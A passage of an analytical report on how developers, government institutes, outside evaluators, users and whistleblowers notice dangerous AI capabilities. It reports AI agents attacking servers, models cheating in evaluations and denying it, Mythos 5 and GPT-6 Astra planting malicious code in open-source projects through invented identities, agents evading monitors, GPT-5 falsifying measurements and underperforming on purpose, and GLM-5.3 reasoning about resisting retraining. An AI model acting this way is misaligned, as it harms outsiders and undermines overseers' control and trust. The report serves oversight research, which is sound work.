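OpenAI's conduct is much easier to explain if it missed the warning signs than if its leaders understood the danger before the break-in and kept it quiet. Its agents attacked its own servers as well as other people's, so executives who understood the danger would have had strong selfish reasons to keep the tests switched off. Yet the company restarted them on 7 July, two days after finding the takeover. OpenAI also told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were hiding an incident. Its enquiry to Hugging Face on 17 July makes sense only if the people who sent it did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed the incident a day after staff made the connection.

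The signals failed in different ways. In late May, the information either was not passed on or did not alarm the people who received it. On 27 June, people who could have recommended a halt received it but misjudged it. On 5 July, the responders and their leaders dealt with the damage to Artifactory without knowing the fact that would have explained it. OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left room for all three mistakes. A protected channel for reporting danger would have been little help to anyone who thought the activity was harmless.

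OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ on how serious these mistakes were. According to the technical report, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" with the benefit of hindsight. According to the accompanying post, they "should have triggered an earlier response". "Could" is compatible with everyone having acted reasonably on what they knew, while "should" means that staff had enough reason to respond earlier and did not. OpenAI also admits in the post that weaknesses in handling early warnings contributed to the incident. It does not explain the difference in wording, but the post is franker and fits the dates better, because by 27 June responders knew both that the agents were communicating and that they were using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network.

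The evidence of suppression is weaker and mostly concerns what happened after the break-in. In its first statement, OpenAI presented the discovery as its own and omitted the earlier signals. The public learned only five weeks later that staff had seen something in May. OpenAI may not have known this on 21 July, since it was still reconstructing events. If the people who approved the statement did know, the omission was misleading, but it would not show that anyone hid the danger before the break-in.

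Staff may also have disagreed about the finding. On 27 June the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was not required, which may mean somebody had asked whether to stop. If a colleague argued for a halt and lost, the published account describes a disagreement as a simple misjudgement. There may have been a similar disagreement within the team that made the observation in late May.

OpenAI's statement about what its leaders did not know is also limited to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It leaves out those in charge of research, who oversaw the training runs in which the message board first appeared, and whoever approved restarting the tests on 7 July. OpenAI has not published the messages between the late-May team and its managers or the record of that approval, which together would mostly settle what these people knew.

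## Government institutes' test reports

Government institutes could make the public less dependent on what developers say about their own models, because the institutes test models themselves and don't sell any. Whether they notice a danger first depends largely on when developers give them access.

### How the institutes get access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI, both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. The two institutes have also tested some models together before release, including an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

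Access is often brief and comes shortly before release, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the institute also had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing whether the model would evade monitors during long tasks. The version that institutes test often has reduced safeguards and may be unfinished, like the snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that AISI tested before the model's release.

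AISI adds specialist knowledge by working with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and CAISI does so through classified testing. CSIS recommends that CAISI also work with the US defence, energy and health departments and the national laboratories to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

The institutes see some models before the public can use them, but mainly as candidates for release. AISI's list of publications includes no test of a model that a developer meant to keep entirely for itself, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. By July 2026, the institute was also attacking the monitors that frontier developers use on their own agents, to find out what the monitors miss.

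### Mythos Preview and its rivals

AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In the second, a model must attack a whole simulated network, known as a cyber range. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

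The ranges had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office computers and never reached the industrial part of the test.

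A month later, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to establish that it was better at The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Anthropic already knew all of this, because its own staff had recognised the model's hacking ability within hours in February. The institute's main contribution was to run the same tests on rival models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's earlier report had put Mythos Preview at 73%, so a gap of three points is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

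This partly supports the sceptics who accused Anthropic of hype, but the alarm may still have been justified. AISI counts both models' gains in hacking ability among the largest it has seen, so people may have been wrong not to be alarmed by GPT-5.5.

The jump also surprised the institute. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the revised trend.

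### Persuasion

In June 2026, researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues). AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

It is unclear whether any developer already knew this. AISI had published large experiments on AI persuasion in the journal *Science* in December 2025, so by June it was publicly known that models could change people's minds, but developers may not have been investigating how models compared with professionals. A government institute can study dangers outside a developer's risk categories, such as persuasion, which is not among the formal risk ratings in the GPT-6 Astra system card. Those ratings cover biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI's ability to improve itself.

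### Cheating in hacking tests

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. AISI defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or leaving its permitted scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that runs the test. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and staff checked the monitor against cases they had found by hand.

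Every model cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The table combines the cheating rates from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* with the scores Digital Watch gives for expert-level tasks.

| Model | Expert-level tasks passed | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 11.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% |
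| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in that comparison | 12.6% |

AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter more. The cheating rates are lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

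Developers already knew that models cheat, and AISI acknowledges that others had documented it. Noticing it doesn't require special access. Even at Mythos Preview's rate of 7.8%, someone who reads 37 transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The institute added a comparison between companies, which a developer that tests only its own models cannot make.

In one case in the report, AISI staff accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and AISI tightened its security.

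### An attack on real people during the institute's own test

Four days after that report, another AISI test went wrong in a similar way. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a comparison of two cyber ranges in which staff ran seven models 122 times in total. The developers' filters against hacking were off, and internet access was deliberately open so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

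On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI found that agents went beyond the test in ten runs, starting on 25 July. It counted 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

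An outsider probably noticed the attack before the security alert. Someone publicly challenged the code, and the agent responded by editing its earlier activity to look harmless, so it was still running at the time. The institute stopped the runs so soon after the alert that the challenge almost certainly came first. However, the outsider had no obvious way of knowing that a frontier model under test was behind the attack.

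AISI presents the incident as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation". That description is generous, because general security monitoring caught the traffic after up to three days and there was no live monitoring of the test itself. AISI is more candid elsewhere in the report, admitting that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

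The government was partly responsible for the missed signal, because AISI had several reasons to reconsider. Its own cheating report described a model that responded to an impossible task by attacking through the internet, and a faulty prompt in some of the July runs again led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI's disclosure was four days old. Anthropic had stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and knew by the next day that Claude models had broken into three organisations. AISI's summary of the incident mentions no warning from Anthropic, and it is unclear whether the company sent one. A warning on 24 July would have given AISI time to close the internet connection before the attack began.

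The figure of nine runs in 43 may exaggerate how readily Mythos 5 starts such an attack. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent, although the detection formula assumes they were. The other five models did nothing similar in a total of 44 runs, but that is too few to rule out a rate of several per cent.

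In August, Anthropic attributed the behaviour to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and noted that its system cards had already described both. But those tendencies are much more general than what the model did, which was to invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI had not seen such deception arise so clearly without prompting, and had not expected anything this severe.

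Anthropic and AISI both published further analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

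### GPT-6 Astra

After the July incidents, AISI knew to check whether GPT-6 Astra would also attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. It ran the test before OpenAI released the model on 3 September. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other language models simulated the whole exercise this time, so Astra could not reach anything real.

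Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside the exercise, a supply-chain attack that reaches a target through software it depends on. It created fake identities and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. By the detection formula, a tester needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour with the first instructions and about 750 with the second. A small change in wording can therefore determine whether a tester with a week sees the behaviour.

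*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a higher rate than the 12% implied by the system card. The two figures may cover different scenarios or count different actions.

OpenAI was the first to recognise what Astra could do. It had already tightened its controls on the model and paused some internal work on it when it said that government agencies would test Astra. OpenAI's own experts then supervised a test in which Astra, without hints, found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Adapting the attack to the browser's official release took another 12 hours.

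The institute's finding about Astra's propensities is much closer to a discovery, because OpenAI's tests suggested the opposite. In them, Astra stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than Sol. Both results can be right, since ordinary coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack anyone. OpenAI knew of the institute's results when it released the model, because it included them in the system card published that day.

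The simulations may not show how Astra would act around real people, because it often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that no real people are involved, it is less dangerous. But in the October study, Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion for bad reasons, which makes this less reassuring.

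AISI also found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. This makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI had already seen the same trend in its own tests, so AISI mostly confirmed it. AISI made a more practical finding by using the model as a customer would. On long hacking runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's system should have provided were missing, which could defeat any monitor that relies on them.

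### Chinese models

The institutes don't need a developer's permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download, but they usually can't start before release. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed US models.

AISI's wider comparison was less reassuring. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, performed about as well on hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. Leading open models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones through most of 2025, and four to seven months behind by mid-2026. Such comparisons help governments estimate how soon a dangerous capability found in a closed model will be available to anyone in an open model, which no company can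 withdraw.

### Late access and a wide view

The objection that institutes arrive too late is largely right for new capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both recognised their models' hacking ability before AISI reported on it, and AISI keeps publishing its results after release. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra went on sale. The report introduced a range called Zero Energy, a company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both Astra models solved it. Such a range is better for finding surprises than one with a planted flaw because it can reveal attacks that its designers did not know were possible. The test would have been more useful in August, before GPT-6 Astra's release.

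Earlier testing would only partly solve this. The worst behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged during weeks of everyday use inside Anthropic, and IST argues that the emphasis should move to releasing models in stages, monitoring them live and repeatedly renewing permission to use them. An institute that tests a model for a week cannot do this itself, but it could check that the developer does. AISI has taken a step in that direction by attacking companies' internal monitors.

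The institutes are valuable more for comparing different companies' models than for finding problems quickly. AISI's tests showed that GPT-5.5 had made about the same jump in capability as Mythos Preview, and that the excuses Mythos 5 gave for its attack were not unique to one company's models. A developer can study its own models in far more detail, but it can mistake an industry-wide problem for its own, or be reassured because a new model is better than its last one.

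Having no product to sell also makes an institute more believable when it reports a danger. But its independence is limited because a developer can withdraw access. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking testers to commit to practices that include blocking internet access by default, confirming that each task has a solution, and monitoring every run as it happens. These conditions are sensible, and AISI had already recognised the need for most of them. Still, an institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody asks it to be.

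### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission relies less on AI companies' goodwill because, since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. According to Euronews, it had already asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. The Commission is following up incidents that both companies had disclosed, so it has not yet been the first to notice anything. Its powers could still help it establish who knew what, which the outside researchers at OpenAI could not do.

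It is unclear whether the Commission's powers cover the stage at which these incidents happened. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing models inside a company. If they are right, the Commission can demand access to a model once it is on the market, but not during the months when only the developer's staff can see what it does.

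## Reports from outside evaluators, independent researchers and users

Outsiders without government backing cannot require an AI company to share anything with them. Some work under contract, a few can read a company's internal records, and the rest have only the product that customers can buy. These arrangements affect what outsiders can notice and what they can tell others.

### Red-teamers under contract

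OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its frontier models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company chooses the experts and the model version they test. It may direct them to particular threats or let them explore freely. The experts write up each finding in a set format, often with the prompt, the model's answer and a severity rating. OpenAI can then turn good examples into automatic tests for later models.

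Outside experts who test an early version of a model without safeguards have the best chance of finding an unexpected ability, but further training may make their findings obsolete. If they test a nearly finished version, their findings apply to the product, but the safeguards may hide what the underlying model can do.

In one campaign, red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into a meaningless-looking string of characters. This matters for security because encoded text can slip past a filter that looks for dangerous words. The finding prompted OpenAI to study whether GPT-4 could encrypt a text that another model could then decrypt, which suggests that OpenAI had no earlier test for this ability. This is a mild example, since hiding text is not a severe harm in itself.

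OpenAI decided what the red-teamers' observation meant. After a campaign, the company's staff work out which findings break an existing policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or change the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red-teamers and the company may disagree about what is safe. A red-teamer who thinks OpenAI has underrated a finding about an unreleased model still needs the company's written approval to publish it.

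Red-teaming is also getting harder. As models become more expert, judging whether an answer is dangerous takes more knowledge, so fewer people are qualified to do it.

### METR's work inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

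The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that this had not been true six months earlier. It counts 44 incidents in METR's report in which agents cheated, overreached or deceived the people they worked for. METR also found that fairly simple tricks could defeat the monitors meant to catch such behaviour.

Staff at the four companies may already have known about many of these 44 incidents, because METR drew on the companies' own information as well as its own tests. But none of the companies could compare its agents with those of the other three.

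According to METR's own thread, reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence METR could use. METR states that nothing the companies redacted was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

A later project is a clearer example of outside specialists finding something a developer had missed. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI used, as of 21 July 2026, to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid being monitored, and METR published the findings in October. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. The flaws were weaknesses in OpenAI's defences rather than a new ability in a model, but an agent that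 can avoid the monitors can also keep its abilities unseen for longer.

### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR's most detailed look at a developer's data concerned AI's ability to speed up AI research. Companies treat this ability as dangerous because each model could help build a stronger one, leaving people less and less time to study each one.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models, so its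 conclusions rest on records and interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with their rate of increase between March 2024 and October 2025. For unreleased models, it could use the date when most employees got access.

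| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or method, which is why the second row is wider. Not everyone on the team agreed with the overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that METR could not publish. All the figures concern tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended work may be slower.

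Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with only the public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. This argument is much harder to make when the unreleased internal models are included. He also notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result surprised well-informed outsiders more than it surprised Anthropic, which had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in an earlier system card.

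METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It calls this share very uncertain, and Anthropic's employees did not agree on it. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes add up, an 80% share means that AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration.

Employees noticed a change in their own work, but their impressions were a poor guide to its effect on the company as a whole. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher explained that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. But an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere. Another researcher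 thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

### Two versions of the August risk report

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

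In the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

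METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's later estimate, based on the benchmark index, which had a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

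The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past. Anthropic could reasonably argue that its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that METR's figure of about two would then be lower if measured against a faster period. But that uncertainty is a reason for the company to explain itself, and readers of the public version could not tell how close to the threshold it thought it was.

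METR had already warned about this part of Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It said that a survey of employees provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

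Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly over how to interpret the numbers in the August report. Anthropic's staff had the numbers first and thought they fell just short of the threshold, while METR thought they might already have reached it. The public wording comes closer to suppression, because it left out the company's own view that the true figure might exceed two. However, Anthropic gave the private version to an outside evaluator and let METR publish its criticism, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to hide the discrepancy.

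In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones, so the change doesn't prove that METR was right about July.

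### More access, less freedom to publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company explained that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own.

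The reason is plausible, since a method that speeds up research at one company would probably help its rivals too. But outsiders cannot judge whether that reason justifies each redaction. METR could at least disclose that important evidence was missing and describe what kinds. It admits that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The terms differed between METR's projects in 2026.

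| Project | What METR examined | Developer's control over the text | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact all of it | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' internal models and some private information | Could redact its own non-public information | Nothing important, except where noted |
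| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence |

The first row comes from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had the most power over that review but used it least, probably because METR had seen no raw data that rivals would want. A statement reporting few or no redactions can therefore mean either that the developer was open with the public or that it showed the evaluator very little.

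Deep access also makes an evaluator more dependent on the developer. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A developer could also mislead an evaluator by choosing which records to provide.

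### Apollo Research and GLM-5.3

Evaluators depend less on developers when they study a model that anyone can use. Apollo Research has worked by invitation, testing GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes gave auditors false measurements, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and underperformed in tests to avoid losing abilities. GPT-5 behaved in these ways less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3.

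On 15 October 2026, Apollo reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals by leading a model to behave well in training to avoid being changed.

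This is a propensity and appeared only occasionally, so it is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 could resist retraining. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* notes similar behaviour elsewhere, saying that models sometimes consider the effect on later versions and may describe those versions as their future selves.

Z.ai had been paying attention to a different danger, hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it delayed releasing the model's weights because of that risk, while selling access to the model online. It may also have noticed the reasoning that Apollo described, since a developer can read its own training records. But Apollo published the finding, and other researchers can look for the same pattern without Z.ai's permission.

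### What people find with the public product

The best-known discovery by ordinary users came in 2020, when players of AI Dungeon and other early users of GPT-3 found that the model gave better answers to arithmetic and other problems if they got it to work through the steps first. Google researchers published a systematic study of the technique in January 2022, and companies later trained models to reason this way by default. The users had little technical access, but there were many of them, and they used the model in ways its developer had not tried.

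In 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether OpenAI's o3, in the version available to any paying developer, could find a flaw he already knew about in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It found the flaw in 8 of 100 attempts. When he gave it more code, it found that flaw only once in 100 attempts, but one of its reports described a serious flaw that nobody had known about.

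At a success rate of 8%, a tester needs 36 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the ability at least once, and at 1% about 300. Heelan could afford this many attempts, and he knew which part of the code to examine and how to recognise a real flaw among many false reports. A user without his training could have read a report of a real flaw without recognising it.

A month earlier, OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity. One flaw, found with an expert's guidance, doesn't contradict that rating. Heelan's experiment was news to the public, but OpenAI's staff may already have seen similar results.

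Users can also detect a widespread change in behaviour within days. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter people excessively and support their delusions, which is dangerous for mentally ill users. Users posted examples, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. This propensity appeared in ordinary conversations, so a huge number of people saw it almost at once.

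OpenAI later acknowledged that, before release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its formal tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. The testers had no measurements to support their impression, and the evidence came from public use.

These cases suggest that the public is best at finding behaviour that is common or that specialists can bring out using a product they already have. Anyone can publish such findings without a developer's approval, and thousands of people can try to repeat them. But by then the model is on sale, and criminals can make the same discovery without telling anyone.

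### Where outsiders can report a dangerous capability

Publishing details of a dangerous capability may teach other people how to use it. Software security has a partial solution, coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes the details after the software's maker has fixed it. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can warn all of them.

A similar system for AI would need a body that receives reports from developers and outsiders, checks them and alerts the people who can defend against the danger. If someone found that a model could break into hospital computers, for example, this body could warn hospitals and the makers of their software before the finding became public. It could also ask other developers to test their models for the same ability.

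AI capabilities are harder to handle than software flaws because there may be nothing to patch. A developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs itself, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. The capability may also have legitimate uses, so the developer may not want to remove it. In such cases, the main benefit of an early report is extra time to prepare.

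People also have reasons not to report. A developer may fear liability or bad publicity, while an independent researcher may have broken the terms of service to make the discovery. Without an agreed definition of a dangerous capability, a government office could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the serious ones.

The United States had part of such a system for a while. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. The order never gave independent researchers a comparable channel, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

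California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. But the law defines these incidents mainly by harm, loss of control or a model's deception of its developer. If a researcher shows that a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help make a weapon, the finding may not count as a reportable incident if no one has used the model that way.

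In the European Union, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk. The alert can be about a capability that has not yet harmed anyone, so it is well suited to reporting unexpected capabilities. Researchers outside the panel would have to persuade it to send one.

None of these channels is a body that accepts reports of dangerous capabilities from any source and warns everyone who needs to prepare. A biologist who discovers that a public model can plan a dangerous experiment can tell the developer or write to a government institute. If the developer disagrees with her, the institute can run its own tests on the model, but it cannot order the developer to change anything.

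## Employees' accounts and collections of whistleblower cases

Employees already work with unreleased models, so they can notice things about them without being invited to test them. According to the detection formula, they should be the first to see most of the unsuspected capabilities that appear before release. If companies often ignored such discoveries, some employees would probably have told the public by now. Insiders have revealed a great deal about AI companies since 2018, but hardly any of it concerns a dangerous capability that the company's testers had missed.

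### Sorting 22 cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which helps insiders at AI companies find legal and expert advice, reviewed more than 70 cases and has published 22 of them. Its *Case Studies* covers six people who gave their names, and its *Anonymous Sources* covers 16 disclosures, mostly to journalists, between March 2025 and February 2026.

The classification below is this report's, not AIWI's. It uses the four states of a dangerous capability and adds a class for cases about a company's conduct. To avoid undercounting capabilities, it treats any evidence about what an AI system does or causes as a finding, even if the harm is not severe or the system is not a frontier model.

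| Class | Cases | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen capability | None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed signal | None | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed finding | Lukasz Krupski (Tesla's Autopilot); Shane Jones (Microsoft's image generator); safety staff's warnings about Grok at X and xAI | 2 | 1 |
| Suppressed finding | Frances Haugen (Facebook's algorithms); Timnit Gebru (risks of language models at Google); OpenAI's research on job losses; child abuse material at xAI | 2 | 2 |
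| Company conduct | Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI's exit agreements); Jack Poulson (Google's censored search engine for China); 13 anonymous cases | 2 | 13 |
| Total | | 6 | 16 |

The zeros in the first two rows are unsurprising, because people can't report a capability that nobody has seen, and someone who sees a warning sign without understanding it has no reason to contact a journalist.

Some of the other placements are debatable. Gebru's manager had approved her research before Google's executives blocked its publication. AIWI describes this as suppression, but it was a disputed finding if the executives sincerely thought the work was poor. The xAI case would be a missed signal if the workers' observations never reached senior managers. Meta's policy of letting chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children counts as conduct because the company's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist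 had approved it, but it arguably concerns what the chatbots did. Even if every doubtful case moved out of the last class, most of the 22 would still be about conduct.

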